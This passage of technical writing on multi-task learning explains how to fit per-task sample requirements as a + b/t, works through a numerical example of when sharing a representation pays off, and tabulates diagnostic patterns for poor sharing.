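Exact sharing gained almost nothing with five features and more with ten or fifteen, which suggests that five are too few. But the differences are small, and most entries have a standard deviation of about 0.2 across repetitions. For exact sharing with five features it was 1.42, so a few runs probably went badly wrong, likely because of optimisation.

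### Fitting a + b/t

An experimenter can find the smallest n at which the shared model reaches the target error for each number of tasks t, and plot it against 1/t. If the theory describes the data, the points lie near a straight line whose intercept is the marginal cost a and whose slope is the fixed cost b.

Suppose that a shared model with ten features needs 600 examples per task with 20 tasks, 290 with 50, 170 with 100 and 110 with 200. A least-squares line gives a ≈ 63 and b ≈ 10,800. With 1,000 tasks, the requirement should fall to about 74. If separate learning needs 1,000 examples per task, sharing begins to pay at

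t = b/(1,000 − a) ≈ 11.5,

or 12 tasks.

For linear classifiers, the ratio b/a should be close to d, and here it is 172. If the inputs have many more than 172 coordinates, most of them probably add little to the difficulty.

The line should be fitted only to values of t above k, where sharing can save examples. Extending it to a single task would give about 10,900 examples instead of the actual 1,000, so the service has to measure directly how many examples a task needs when learned separately. The largest t should also be comparable with b/a, because if all the points have far fewer tasks, b/t dominates and the data hardly determine a.

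If the shared model's error levels off above the target, no n is large enough to reach the target. One can then fit the error itself, for example as floor + √((A + B/t)/n) in the agnostic setting, where A and B play the roles of a and b. Noisy labels also produce a positive floor, so the sign of poor sharing is how far the floor lies above the limiting error of learning each task separately.

### Reading the results

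In the table, "inference" marks readings that follow from the bounds. The others rest on experiments.

| Pattern | Likely cause | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| As n grows, the shared error levels off above the separate error, and a larger k lowers it | k too small | Inference, supported by the simulations of Maurer and colleagues with too few features |
| The shared error stays high until k is close to d or t | Unrelated tasks | Inference |
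| At fixed n, the shared error is still falling as t grows | Too few tasks | Simulations by Tian and colleagues, where the error fell with t and then levelled off |
| The training error rises with k, or varies widely between random starts | Optimisation failure | Inference |
| Most methods get worse when a few particular tasks join | Outlier tasks | Simulations by Tian and colleagues |

A shared representation can fit even unrelated tasks if k is large enough, because sharing imposes no restriction once k reaches d or t. The test therefore needs many more tasks than features.

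The same fact can be used to check the optimiser. A model with k + 1 features can represent any model with k, so the lowest possible training error cannot rise with k. When k reaches the smaller of d and t, this minimum must equal the training error of the best separate classifiers. If a shared network with that many features has a higher training error, the service should fix the training procedure before drawing any conclusion about the tasks.
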